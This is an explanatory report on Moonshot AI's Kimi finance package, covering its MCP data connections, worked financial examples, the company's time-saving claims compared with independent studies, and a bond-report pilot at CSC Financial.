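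Moonshot's prospectus may settle some of this earlier, because company accounts normally disclose business with related parties. But a venture firm with a small stake might not count as one, so its payments could be reported only as part of the total. A statement from the customer would be more useful. Andy Fang, the technology chief of the American delivery company DoorDash, has said that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi and gets better quality at a lower cost, as Gordon reported. None of the investors or sponsors among Kimi's named finance users is known to have given that much detail.

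## How Kimi gets data from S&P Global, Wind and EDGAR

Moonshot has published more about the package's data connections than about the institutions that use it. Its manuals list the sources and describe how the model reaches them and how Moonshot charges for queries. The connections let Kimi fetch current figures while it works on an answer. Relying on its training alone, a language model may give an outdated number or a plausible one that no company ever reported.

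### One request, step by step

Kimi fetches data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which AI applications exchange requests and replies with outside software. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). Connecting five AI applications to five databases could take 25 separate pieces of software without a common format, but with MCP it takes only ten programs, one for each application and each database.

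The data supplier's program, called an MCP server, offers a set of tools. Each tool is a named operation with a description of the inputs it accepts. For example, a tool might take a company and a year and return the company's income statement. According to the software company Zuplo's glossary, the model can find and use tools by itself, so the user doesn't have to say which database to search.

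Kimi's software first requests the list of tools and adds it to the text the model reads. Two users may get different lists, because the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) allows a server to leave out tools that a user doesn't have permission for. If a subscription excludes the accounts of private companies, for instance, the model may never receive the tool that fetches them, and might take the figures from the open web instead.

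The model then picks a tool and writes a request, which Kimi's software sends to the server. The example request and reply below use an invented tool, but the figures come from Walmart's annual report.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_income_statement",
            "arguments": {"company": "WMT",
                          "period_end": "2025-01-31"}}}
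```

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"structuredContent": {
   "company": "Walmart Inc.",
   "period_end": "2025-01-31",
   "unit": "USD millions",
   "total_revenue": 680985,
   "operating_income": 29348,
   "source": "Form 10-K, statement of income"}}}
```

The number 7 links the reply to the request, and WMT is Walmart's stock symbol. A real request also includes the protocol version and the application's name. Since July 2026, each request has contained everything the server needs to answer it, according to the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026). A supplier can therefore spread requests over many machines, which helps when a product like Kimi Work runs hundreds of agents at once.

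Before replying, the server checks whether the user may have the data. Kensho's *Integrating Custom AI Apps and Agents with the LRA MCP Server* describes how this works at S&P Global, which owns Kensho. Every request must include an access token, a piece of code that identifies the user and the data they may see. The token expires after an hour. Users can each log in with an S&P account, or their company's server can obtain the token and send their requests for them, so that they don't have to log in to S&P.

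Finally, Kimi's software adds the reply to the model's working text. The model can then quote the figures, put them in a spreadsheet or run a calculation on them. It has access only to the replies it has received, not the whole database, and each reply takes up some of the text it can process. A request for two figures uses less of this space than one that returns a company's full accounts. The connections in Kimi Datasource, the data plugin for Kimi Code, are read-only, so an agent cannot use them to place a trade.

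Moonshot distributes the connections as plugins. A plugin can combine an MCP connection with written instructions for using it, according to a Kimi help page, and Kimi shows a notice in its reply when it uses one. Analysts can check for that notice, because without it a figure may have come from a web page or from the model's training.

### Licensed and public sources

Some of Kimi's sources sell their data, and others give it to anyone.

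| Source | Main contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Company accounts, market data, transcripts of results calls | Licensed |
| Wind | Chinese and international market and company data | Licensed |
| Eastmoney | Chinese market data and news | Licensed |
| Caixin | Financial news; bond, fund and futures data | Licensed |
| Crunchbase | Start-ups and their funding rounds | Licensed |
| EDGAR | Filings by companies listed in the US | Free, without an account |
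| FRED | Economic statistics, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | Free; programs need a free key |
| IMF | Exchange rates, government finances, balance of payments | Free |
| World Bank | Development and economic statistics for most countries | Free |

Moonshot needs no commercial contract to connect to any of the last four sources, but free data can still carry conditions. FRED, for example, republishes some series owned by private companies, which may restrict further use.

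Moonshot's own lists of data sources don't quite match. Its announcement mentions neither EDGAR nor Crunchbase. The Kimi Code manual, Kimi's *Plugins*, adds EDGAR, FRED, the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and China's statistics bureau, but neither it nor the help page's list of plugins includes Crunchbase. The claim that Crunchbase is a partner comes from CNews, which attributed it to Moonshot via CNBC. Plugins vary by region, so Crunchbase may be available only in some places, but it is the least well documented source in the table.

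Wind is much easier to find. Kimi's *Plugin Center* shows that it has its own plugin and comes built into the desktop program. The manual lists it as a source of share prices, company accounts, valuations and analysts' estimates covering mainland China, Hong Kong and the US. It is probably the most useful connection in the package for an analyst of mainland companies, since those companies generally don't file with the SEC.

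Users of Kimi Datasource pay for each query with credits from their Kimi plan, not through an account with the data supplier. Moonshot therefore probably holds the data licences itself, or buys the data through an intermediary, and recovers the cost from its users. Some plugins on the website instead send users to the supplier's login page, but the help page doesn't list which ones.

A licence to view data does not automatically include the right to publish it. An analyst who copies 200 figures from Wind into a client report may need Wind's permission, even if Kimi allows the copying. The help page tells users to read the terms of the outside company, which sets its own rules for handling data. The manual gives no terms for Wind, Caixin or S&P Global, so a firm would have to obtain them before relying on the connection.

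Kimi Work also includes a tool for building custom plugins, which Moonshot says can connect a customer's existing data subscriptions. The customer would then use the data under its own contract with the supplier, if that contract allows use with an outside AI model.

### S&P Global's side of the connection

Moonshot lists S&P Global Market Intelligence, the division that sells company data, as a plugin and, according to CNews, called it an industry partner. S&P Global is not known to have commented publicly on Kimi. The plugins for S&P Global and the SEC are older than the finance package, as a July copy of Kimi's *Plugins* help page already listed both.

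S&P has said much more about its connections to other AI companies. S&P Global (2025) announced a connection to Anthropic's Claude in July 2025. Later press releases covered Amazon's Quick Suite (December 2025), ChatGPT (February 2026) and the platform of the Canadian company Cohere (June 2026). Kensho's *S&P Global AI Data Portal* also lists Google's Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot, Glean and Databricks as products with a ready-made connection, but it does not list Kimi.

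Moonshot's connection could still be authorised. Kensho says its service works with any application that supports MCP, and that more ready-made connections are coming. Moonshot could be an ordinary paying customer whose own server obtains the access tokens. S&P might also prefer not to advertise a Chinese customer that the US government has accused of copying an American model. But "partner" can suggest a joint announcement or product, and the only public evidence of a partnership comes from Moonshot.

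The terms for the other AI products are clearer. To add S&P's data to Claude, the owner of a company's team account logs in with credentials from Kensho, according to Kensho's *LLM-Ready API MCP Servers*. Amazon's customers need a subscription to S&P Global Market Intelligence, and S&P must authorise their account, as AWS's *Using third party data in Quick Research (S&P Global Market Intelligence)* explains. Access through ChatGPT is separate from an ordinary login to Capital IQ, S&P's main company database, according to the product listing by S&P Global (2026). Customers of these products deal with S&P directly, while Kimi Datasource users apparently don't. This is more convenient for users, but it is unclear what Moonshot has bought on their behalf.

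It is also unclear which data Kimi users get. Kensho's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five collections in its standard subscription: recent company accounts from Capital IQ, business relationships, transcripts of results calls, company profiles and transactions. Kensho has since added data on company events and on professionals, and sells these collections individually or in a bundle. In its manual, Moonshot names Capital IQ as a source and promises annual reports, standardised accounts, the 50 largest shareholders and consensus forecasts for US companies, but doesn't say which of these come from S&P. Kimi may therefore not give customers everything in a Capital IQ subscription.

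Kensho says that S&P's basic retrieval service sends S&P only the request for data, not the words the user typed. The request can still be revealing, for instance if a bank suddenly asks for ten years of a possible takeover target's accounts. Moonshot's servers normally process the full question, unless the customer runs the model on its own machines.

### Why EDGAR needs no agreement

The SEC requires companies listed in the US to file regular reports, which it publishes on EDGAR for anyone to read. US companies file their annual reports on Form 10-K, and most foreign companies use Form 20-F. The SEC allows anyone, including Moonshot, to copy and redistribute this material without asking permission.

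Moonshot therefore did not need anyone to grant it access to EDGAR or to the IMF and World Bank databases. Kimi's connection to EDGAR is useful, but it does not imply American approval.

Besides its website, the SEC runs four main interfaces that programs can use without a password or key:

- *Submissions* returns a company's details and its history of filings.
- *Company concept* returns every value a company has reported for one item, such as operating income.
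- *Company facts* returns all the items that a company has reported in machine-readable form.
- *Frames* returns one item for all companies in a given year or quarter.

These work because companies label the numbers in their financial statements in XBRL (Extensible Business Reporting Language). Each number has a tag for what it measures, such as `OperatingIncomeLoss` for operating income, along with the company, period and unit. A program can use the tag to find a number without interpreting the layout of a table, which document-reading software often gets wrong.

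Companies have some choice in which XBRL tags they use. The standard US vocabulary has several tags for revenue, including `Revenues` and a longer one for revenue from contracts with customers, so two similar companies may use different tags. If no standard tag fits, a company can create its own. The tags cover the financial statements but not the "adjusted" profits that companies promote in press releases, so an agent that needs those figures has to read ordinary text.

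The SEC limits each user to ten requests a second and temporarily blocks those who exceed the limit. It also asks that programs identify themselves with a name and an email address. If 300 agents each sent one request through a single Moonshot server, the queue would take 30 seconds to clear. Moonshot could avoid most of this wait by keeping its own copy of the structured data, which the SEC also offers as large files that it updates every night.

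The manual lists more than 8,000 "US-listed filings", but EDGAR holds many millions. Moonshot may mean filings from 8,000 companies, or a selection it prepared in advance. An analyst who can't find an old report or an obscure form through Kimi should check EDGAR directly before concluding that it doesn't exist.

### Comparing Walmart and Target

A comparison of two American retailers shows what an agent has to get right. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Walmart or Target had the higher operating margin in the year that ended around 1 February 2025. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, but before interest and tax:

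Operating margin = operating income ÷ revenue × 100%

The agent would look up each company's filing history, open the 10-K for that year and take two figures from the income statement. The figures below come from those two reports.

| | Walmart | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Year ended | 31 January 2025 | 1 February 2025 |
| Company's name for that year | Fiscal 2025 | 2024 |
| Revenue | $680,985 million | $106,566 million |
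| Operating income | $29,348 million | $5,566 million |
| Operating margin | 4.31% | 5.22% |

Target kept about 5.2 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income, compared with 4.3 cents at Walmart. Walmart's operating income was still more than five times as large because Walmart sells so much more.

The second row of the table is easy to get wrong. The two companies' figures cover almost the same twelve months, but Walmart names its fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, and Target after the one in which it begins. If the analyst asks only for "2024", an agent that matches the labels will use Walmart's fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024. Walmart's margin that year was 4.17%, from operating income of $27,012 million on revenue of $648,125 million. Using that year widens the gap between the companies' margins from 0.91 to 1.05 percentage points and leaves out Walmart's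 improvement over the following year.

EDGAR's structured data can make this mistake more likely because its fiscal-year field describes the filing rather than the individual figure. A 10-K normally reports income figures for three years, and the company facts data labels all three with that filing's fiscal year. A program therefore has to select figures by their start and end dates.

Definitions can also differ. Walmart reports "net sales" of $674,538 million separately from total revenue, which includes another $6,447 million of membership fees and other income. Dividing operating income by net sales gives 4.35%, which Walmart's report rounds to 4.4%, but this counts membership income in the profit and not in the revenue. That works for comparing Walmart with its own past, but dividing by total revenue gives a better comparison with Target.

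S&P's standardised accounts add another version of a company's figures. Suppliers like S&P rearrange companies' statements to make them comparable, and may treat an unusual item, such as the cost of closing a factory, differently from the company itself. Both versions can be legitimate, but comparing one company's figure from S&P with another's from EDGAR can mislead if the difference in method goes unnoticed.

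Companies also revise past figures. For example, 3M first reported 2023 sales of $32.7 billion. After it spun off its health care business in April 2024, its next annual report gave 2023 sales as $24.6 billion, excluding health care so that readers could compare the remaining business across years. An agent that takes revenue from one report and operating income from the other will calculate the wrong margin, because only one of the two figures includes health care.

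Unit errors are less of a problem for a margin than for most figures, because the units cancel out when both numbers use the same one. EDGAR's data gives Walmart's revenue in single dollars, as 680985000000, while the printed table uses millions. Mixing the two would give an absurd margin that anyone should notice. Translating between Chinese and English is riskier, because Chinese sources often count in 亿, units of 100 million, and it is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten. That would shrink Walmart's revenue to $68 billion, less than Target's, and raise its margin to an implausible 43%. With a less familiar company, the same error could go unnoticed.

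The agent must also find the right company. Many businesses have similar names, and a subsidiary may file its own accounts. Kensho recommends S&P's company number as the most reliable identifier, then the stock symbol, then the legal name.

A good database cannot prevent most of these errors, because the model writes the requests. Kensho's *Financial intelligence that speaks your language* promises that the company's retrieval service always gives the same answer to the same question, but Kimi may turn one vague question from a user into different requests on different days. Kensho says that accuracy depends on the customer's model and software. It reports query accuracy of more than 98% at RBC Capital Markets, a Canadian investment bank with its own AI platform. If the four figures in the Walmart and Target comparison each came from a separate query with 98% accuracy, all four would be right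 about 92% of the time.

### Can users trace the numbers?

Moonshot says in its announcement that users can check key numbers against the original source, and that the source and definition of each are clear. 联合早报 repeated the claim without testing it, and no outside test of Kimi's citations is publicly known. The manual says only that its sources are "all traceable to their original publishers". The publisher's name helps, but an analyst who is told only that a figure comes from "SEC EDGAR" may still have to search a hundred pages for it.

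For the Walmart margin, a useful citation would give the form, filing date, fiscal year-end and income statement line for both inputs. It would also show the formula, because 4.31% doesn't appear in Walmart's report. EDGAR makes this possible because its company facts data includes the period and the filing's serial number for each figure. A reviewer can open the report for free and check both figures in a few minutes, so Moonshot's claim is realistic for US companies' annual accounts if Kimi shows the user these details.

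S&P's system can be even more precise. Kensho says that a citation can link to the exact paragraph of a 10-K or a transcript, and that users can see the query that produced a figure from a database. These links open in S&P's own software, though, so a Kimi user without an S&P account might be unable to follow them. The same could happen with Wind, whose customers usually read its data on a paid terminal.

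Checking a citation against its source will reveal an invented source or a miscopied number, but it can miss other errors. Suppose Kimi reports that Walmart's margin was 4.4% and Target's was 5.2%, and cites both annual reports. Walmart's report contains 4.4% and Target's accounts support 5.2%, but the two percentages use different definitions of revenue. A figure from the wrong fiscal year would also match its source. The reviewer therefore also has to check whether each number answers the question.

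Moonshot seems to accept this, since its compliance measures include human review and the manual says that AI-generated answers are "for reference only". Reviewers will save the most time on public companies, because they can check the answers against official filings. For a private start-up, the figure in a commercial database may be an estimate or something the founders told a reporter, and even a perfect citation would lead only to the database entry.

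## Four sample tasks and the time Moonshot says they save

Once Kimi has the right figures, it uses nine skills written by Moonshot to turn them into a model, a report or a set of slides. Moonshot's announcement includes four examples of finished work, each with a claimed time saving. Moonshot also says that at institutions already using the package, data handling and first drafts now take hours instead of days. 联合早报 repeated that claim and attributed it to the company.

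### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *What are skills* describes an open format in which a skill is a folder with one required file for its name, a short description and the instructions. The folder can also contain small programs, templates and reference material. A skill for commenting on company results might include instructions for Kimi to compare profit with analysts' forecasts, explain any gap above 5%, and fit the answer into a one-page template.

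According to Moonshot AI's *What are Skills?*, Kimi starts a conversation with only the names and brief descriptions of its skills, and loads the full instructions for one if it fits the request. Or users can choose a skill by typing a slash, which is safer when a request could match two. They can also create skills, for instance by uploading a document whose style they want Kimi to copy. A bank could do this with its credit report template.

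Moonshot AI recommends skills for repeated work and ordinary requests for one-off tasks. The table lists the job each of the nine names refers to.

| Skill | The job |
|---|---|
| Institutional financial modelling | Building a spreadsheet that projects a company's accounts and estimates its value |
| Institutional research report | Writing a long study of a company or industry |
| Institutional slides | Making a presentation for clients or a committee |
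| Dynamic financial charts | Drawing charts that move or respond to the user |
| Results comment | Writing a short note after a company reports its results |
| Consensus map | Collecting and comparing analysts' forecasts |
| Portfolio review | Working out why a set of investments gained or lost money |
| Morning briefing | Summarising news about the investments a user holds |
| Hong Kong IPO lens | Studying companies that are applying to list in Hong Kong |

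Moonshot uses only the first three of these in its examples, and it doesn't name a skill in the credit example. Analysts may use the morning briefing and the results comment most often, but Moonshot gives no time saving for either.

### A model of a commercial space company

The first example is for investment banks and private equity funds. Kimi received a commercial space company's management accounts, audit reports and material from due diligence (a buyer's investigation before a deal). It produced an Excel model with assumptions that users can adjust, and a table of valuations for comparable companies. Moonshot says the work took 0.5–1 person-days instead of 5–7.

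A small model of an invented rocket company shows what this work involves. The analyst starts with revenue, assuming 10 launches next year, two more each year after that, and a price of $20 million per launch. Running costs are $60 million a year plus $10 million per launch. The company pays 25% tax on its profit and spends $30 million a year on equipment. The remaining money is its free cash flow, the cash available to its owners and lenders.

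| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches (number) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Revenue | 200 | 240 | 280 | 320 | 360 |
| Running costs | 160 | 180 | 200 | 220 | 240 |
| Profit before tax | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Tax | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Equipment | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Free cash flow | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Value today | 0 | 12.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 34.0 |

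The last row allows for the fact that investors prefer money now to money later, especially from a risky company. With a discount rate of 12% a year, the formula is:

Value today = free cash flow ÷ 1.12^(number of years)

The $15 million in year 2 is therefore worth about $12 million today (15 ÷ 1.12²). The five years together are worth $96 million.

The company will presumably still exist after year 5. If its free cash flow then grows by 3% a year indefinitely, the standard formula for its value at the end of year 5 is:

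60 × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = $687 million

Discounting that by five years gives $390 million today, so the whole company is worth about $486 million. Four-fifths of this comes from years the table doesn't cover.

The analyst then checks the result against similar companies. Suppose investors value three of them, counting shares and debt, at 2, 2.5 and 3 times next year's revenue. At those multiples the rocket company would be worth between $400 million and $600 million, so $486 million looks reasonable.

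Suppose a competitor forces the price of a launch down 10%, from $20 million to $18 million. Costs stay the same, so free cash flow falls to −15, −3, 9, 21 and 33 in the five years, and the value of the company drops 51%, to $237 million. The comparable companies method would still give $360 million to $540 million, because it uses only revenue. The analyst would have to decide which result to trust.

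An agent can do this arithmetic in seconds. If it builds the spreadsheet with formulas, changing the price in one cell will update every figure that depends on it. If it types "200" for revenue instead of a formula, the value will stay at $486 million whatever price the analyst enters. A reviewer should therefore change a few inputs and check whether the result moves.

A real model has hundreds of lines, and someone has to reconcile the management accounts with the audited ones, so a saving of several days is believable. But choosing between $18 million and $20 million requires knowing the customers and the competition. Kimi can collect evidence on prices, but a professional advising a buyer will want to examine that assumption personally. If the whole deal takes 20 person-days and building the model takes six of them, cutting that to three-quarters of a day reduces the total by about 26%.

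### A report on the quantum industry

In the second example, Kimi used the research report skill to write a long study of quantum technology, based on interviews with experts and material from companies' results presentations. Moonshot says the research cycle fell from 10–20 days to about two.

These appear to be calendar days, since Moonshot doesn't call them person-days as it does in the first example. Much of a research cycle can be spent waiting for an expert to return a call or an editor to read a draft. Arranging and holding several interviews within two days would be difficult even with an AI assistant, so the interviews had probably taken place before the two days began. If the original 10–20 days included finding the experts, the two figures don't cover the same work.

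The agent would read the transcripts, search for market figures and company news, compare the sources and write the text. Moonshot AI says Kimi's general research skill requires at least ten rounds of searching. A long industry report probably needs more. An agent has an advantage here because it can read dozens of documents in the time a person takes to read one. But quantum technology is a hard subject for this kind of report because companies count their qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in different ways, and many market forecasts rest on guesses about machines that nobody has built yet. A fluent report could repeat the companies' optimism, and a reader without technical knowledge might not notice.

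Moonshot has a separate skill that turns a finished report into an interactive web page, where readers can drag a slider to change an assumption. This would suit a quantum market forecast, since readers could see how much the forecast depends on when useful machines arrive.

### A bank's credit file

Before a bank lends to a company, an employee prepares a report on the company's business, finances and repayment record. In the third example, Kimi wrote one from a prospectus, notes from the bank's enquiries and credit-record data. The report recommended whether to accept the borrower, suggested terms and listed the risks. Moonshot says preparing one client's materials became more than five times as efficient. 聯合新聞網 limited the claim to "some" credit cases.

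Moonshot doesn't say how many hours this example took with or without Kimi. Its Chinese wording, 提升5倍以上, is slightly ambiguous. It literally means an increase of more than five times, which would make the work more than six times as fast, but many writers use the phrase loosely to mean more than five times as fast. The difference is small in practice, because a ten-hour job would take about 1 hour 40 minutes at six times the speed and two hours at five times.

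The prospectus suggests that the borrower was listed or preparing to list. Such a company has already published audited accounts and a long description of its risks, which makes it one of the easiest borrowers to write about. A family-owned factory with incomplete books would be a much harder test, and the time might go into obtaining documents that Kimi can't fetch.

The recommendation to accept or reject the borrower needs the most care. An employee who receives a confident conclusion in a neat report may not look as hard for reasons to disagree, and one bad loan can cost the bank more than it saves on hundreds of reports. Under the review measure Moonshot is developing with CSC Financial, staff check such drafts, and decisions still go through the institution's normal approval process. Moonshot doesn't say whether the credit example used that measure.

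### A pet insurance presentation

The last example is a 21-page presentation for an insurer's investment committee. Kimi used the slides skill to set out the size of the pet insurance market, how competitors price their policies, and their unit economics, meaning the profit or loss on a single policy. Moonshot says this cut the work from 7–10 person-days to about two.

In an invented example, a policy sells for ¥600 a year. The insurer expects to pay ¥360 in claims, ¥150 to win the customer and ¥60 in administration, which leaves a profit of ¥30. If claims are 10% higher than expected, it loses ¥6. The committee would need to see that calculation, and a polished slide that shows only the ¥30 profit would be misleading.

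The old figure of seven to ten days is about three to four hours per page for 21 pages, assuming an eight-hour day. That is slow for formatting but plausible if it includes collecting competitors' prices and arguing over the message of each slide. Moonshot says the time is saved in making the slides, and that Kimi organises the analysis into a presentation. If people had already done the analysis, seven to ten days is a high estimate for the remaining work. The new figure is about 45 minutes per page, which leaves time for a person to check and correct each one. Some corrections are quick, since users of Kimi Work can circle part of a chart to edit its data, change its type or add a growth rate.

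### How large the savings would be

Moonshot's figures are mostly ranges, so the savings are ranges too. The lowest ratio below is the shortest old time divided by the longest new time, and the highest is the longest old time divided by the shortest new time.

| Example | Before | After | Times faster | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space company model | 5–7 person-days | 0.5–1 person-day | 5–14 | 80–93% |
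| Quantum report | 10–20 days | about 2 days | 5–10 | 80–90% |
| Credit file | not given | not given | more than 5 | more than 80% |
| Pet insurance slides | 7–10 person-days | about 2 person-days | 3.5–5 | 71–80% |

The extremes may never have occurred. If a simple model went from five days to half a day and a complicated one from seven days to one, the speedup ranges from 7 to 10 times. Only the financial model fits the claim that work measured in days now takes hours. The quantum report and the slides still take about two days.

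Moonshot's figures for how long the tasks used to take are at least believable. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), which studied 34 finance professionals using ChatGPT to value a fictional tyre maker, says that teams of analysts normally spend days or even weeks on a valuation. The researchers set a ten-hour limit, so their study can't show how much time ChatGPT saved.

Moonshot doesn't say how anyone measured the time these tasks took without Kimi. A manager's recollection, a timesheet and a controlled comparison could produce very different figures. Moonshot also doesn't say who did the tasks with Kimi. A Moonshot engineer who helped write the skill would probably get a good result faster than an analyst using it for the first time. The company doesn't say how many attempts each example took either, or whether the four were typical jobs or the best of many.

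Checking time could change the figures most, because Moonshot's general claim covers only data handling and first drafts. Suppose a financial model needs one day of checking whether a person or Kimi builds it. The totals become 6–8 person-days without Kimi and 1.5–2 with it, so Kimi makes the work 3 to 5.3 times as fast instead of 5 to 14. If the reviewer trusts Kimi less than a colleague and spends two days checking its version, the range falls to 2 to 3.2 times. Moonshot gives neither the checking time nor the number of errors reviewers found. Its pilot with CSC Financial is better documented, because Moonshot at least says how many bond reports the pilot covered.

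The examples also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. China Daily reported that Moonshot trained that model further on practical tasks, including analyzing financial documents. The same four jobs might now go faster or need fewer corrections.

### Independent studies of time saved

The closest independent comparison comes from staff at the US Federal Reserve. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) asked three financial analysts to find facts in the public documents of nine large European banks. The analysts answered some questions by searching the PDFs themselves. For the others, they first had to accept an AI tool's initial answer. At least two weeks later, they returned to those questions and could ask the tool follow-up questions or consult the documents. The study used carefully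 reviewed answers from an earlier research team as the standard.

| Method | Minutes per question | Answers matching the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.0 | 52.9% |
| First AI answer only | 0.3 | 58.9% |
| AI with follow-up | 1.2 | 65.9% |

With follow-up, the analysts worked about 3.3 times as fast and got more answers right. The figure of 0.3 minutes for accepting the first answer is probably too low, because the researchers counted anything under a minute as half a minute and the three analysts' averages were between 0.5 and 0.7 minutes. Accepting the first answer probably made the analysts six to eight times as fast.

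This is similar to what Moonshot claims for its slides and a little below its other examples, even though the tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. But by the study's standard, a third of the answers were wrong, including well over half of those to the most complex questions. Botti and colleagues measured only a first attempt, whereas the earlier team had spent much longer on each question because its members reviewed and discussed the answers. The effect also varied between people. The analyst who knew most about AI tools went from 33% right to 75%, while the one who knew most about banking fell from 73% to 67%. Three people are too few to generalise from, but a bank that tests Kimi only with enthusiasts could easily overestimate the benefit.

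A much larger experiment found a smaller gain. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use either one of 13 AI models or no AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. People with AI earned 81% more per minute, and since the basic pay for each task was fixed, they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast. Experienced professionals also graded their work 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

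The gain was far smaller on tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as taking data from long PDFs and running statistical tests. The AI added only 18 cents a minute on these tasks, compared with 83 cents on analytical ones, and the 18 cents could have been due to chance. Financial modelling is closer to the multi-step tasks. But the participants had a text-only chatbot that couldn't open files or use a spreadsheet, so Merali warns that the experiment may underestimate AI on such tasks. Kimi's agents can do both, so the result is weak evidence of how fast they would be.

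Merali also found that, on the analytical tasks, output from the strongest models alone scored about 5 to 6 out of 7, but work by people using those models scored about 4.3, apparently because they made good drafts worse. Reviewers of Kimi's reports will therefore catch more errors if they have clear instructions and enough time, and don't simply rewrite the text to suit their taste.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency in Clinical Trial* (2026) studied similar document work in medicine. Staff extracted details from clinical trial plans faster and more accurately with an AI tool, and most found the job easier. Whole banking jobs are harder for AI. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* tested models on tasks that took bankers up to eight hours, and the best model completed 33.8% of them successfully.

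Analysts may also use the time they save to do more work. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined research reports from before and after the data supplier FactSet introduced an AI platform. In each of the first two quarters of 2024, reports by analysts with FactSet gained an average of about two text sources and half a valuation method relative to other analysts' reports. The study measured the reports' content, not the hours spent on them. If Kimi's users respond the same way, their institutions may get more thorough reports but not the shorter working days that Moonshot's figures suggest.

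## CSC Financial's bond reports and the checks on the agent

The best-documented use of Kimi in finance is a pilot at the Chinese broker CSC Financial, where an agent drafted short reports for investors in corporate bonds. Moonshot says staff time per report fell from about 30 minutes to 10. The pilot also tested checks on what the agent may read and do, which the two companies call a risk assessment gateway.

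### Why bond trustees write reports

A company that sells bonds, known as the issuer, borrows from many investors at once. These investors rarely know each other and can sell their bonds at any time, so Chinese rules require the issuer to hire a trustee to protect their interests. The trustee can be the securities firm that sold the bonds, but the Securities Association of China's code of conduct for trustees, *公司债券受托管理人执业行为准则*, bars any firm that guarantees them.

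The trustee monitors whether the issuer can still pay, checks how it spends the borrowed money, and reports to bondholders at least once a year. It must also publish an interim report within five working days of when it learned, or should have learned, of certain events, as the law firm Han Kun explained in *公司债券受托管理人责任研究（二）* (2023). These include the issuer spending the money on something other than what it promised, or a substantial change in a guarantee behind the bonds. Issuers also have to announce major changes in their finances, such as new borrowing worth more than 20% of their net assets at the end of the previous year.

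CITIC Securities' *Temporary Trustee Management Report* is an example from another broker. On 22 May 2026 the securities regulator's Sichuan office sent a warning letter to Yibin Tianyuan Group, which had been late to disclose a large investment gain after losing control of a subsidiary. CITIC Securities, as trustee, told bondholders about the letter in the six-page report and said it would not affect the company's normal operations.

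Trustees publish these reports to everyone at once. Because bonds change hands, a trustee can't know how to reach every holder, and Han Kun warned that telling some of them first could amount to insider trading. A later article in the same series said routine monitoring and reporting are a very heavy burden for trustees. Software can reduce part of this work by helping with drafting.

### From announcement to finished report

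In the pilot, the agent identified what an issuer had announced, found the affected bonds for which CSC Financial was trustee, and drafted the report, according to Moonshot's announcement, which Wallstreetcn reprinted. Staff reviewed the draft and made the decisions.

The agent has to work out from each announcement what happened, when, and whether it calls for a report. Companies publish many routine notices, and treating too many of them as important will produce useless drafts. Ignoring an important notice could cause the trustee to miss its deadline.

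The agent needs CSC Financial's own records to find the bonds. An issuer may have several bonds, some of which have matured or have a different trustee. The pilot covered more than 100 bonds from more than 50 issuers, or about two each. A reviewer could easily overlook a missing bond, since everything else in the draft might be correct.

The report also has to explain the event, and Han Kun noted that it should focus on how the event affects investors' rights and what the trustee has done or will do to protect them. Kimi can copy the date of a warning letter from the issuer's announcement, but deciding whether the letter makes repayment less likely requires knowledge of the company. The issuer has an interest in playing the matter down, so an agent that works mainly from the issuer's text may present its reassurances as the trustee's own opinion.

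Trustees relied heavily on issuers for information long before they had AI. In its annual report on China Railway Investment's bonds, *中国铁路投资有限公司公司债券2021年度受托管理事务报告* (2022), CSC Financial said that all its content came from documents or explanations the issuer had provided.

The agent starts work only after an issuer announces something, but a company in trouble may keep quiet, so the trustee still has to look for problems. The Shanghai Stock Exchange has guidelines for monitoring, classifying and investigating bonds that may not be repaid. For the riskiest bonds that have not yet defaulted, the trustee has to visit the company, and Han Kun pointed out that phone calls, emails or a standard questionnaire are not enough. Moonshot doesn't claim that its agent helps with this work, which probably matters more to bondholders than how quickly a report is written.

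### What the pilot measured

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per report | about 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Staff time for 60 reports (calculated) | about 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Connection to CSC Financial's internal systems | two months (planned) | three working days |

The pilot covered slightly more than 60 reports. Saving 20 minutes on each comes to about 20 hours, or two and a half working days for one person. Moonshot doesn't say how long the pilot lasted, so the yearly saving is unknown. The shorter drafting time may be most useful when several issuers announce problems in the same week and a small team has to meet a separate deadline for each.

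The claimed threefold speedup is smaller than any that Moonshot claims for its four sample tasks. It is also close to the 3.3-fold speedup that Botti and colleagues measured when analysts used an AI tool to search bank documents. The figure is believable, then, but nobody outside the two companies is known to have checked it.

The shorter connection time could be worth more than the 20 hours staff saved on the reports. But Moonshot compares it with a plan, and a broker's software plans may include plenty of spare time. Moonshot doesn't say how many engineers did the work, or whether the three days included building the gateway. If one engineer worked three eight-hour days, the connection took 24 hours, slightly more than the reports saved. CSC Financial would then need to produce more reports, or add more agents, to save more time than it spent.

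Moonshot expects CSC Financial to add more agents. New ones can use the same gateway and compliance checks, so the broker would not have to redesign them each time. In the annual report summary that 中国证券报 (2026) printed in March, CSC Financial said it would also use large AI models to control risk in its lending against shares, which had ¥5.8 billion outstanding at the end of 2025. It didn't name a supplier in that passage.

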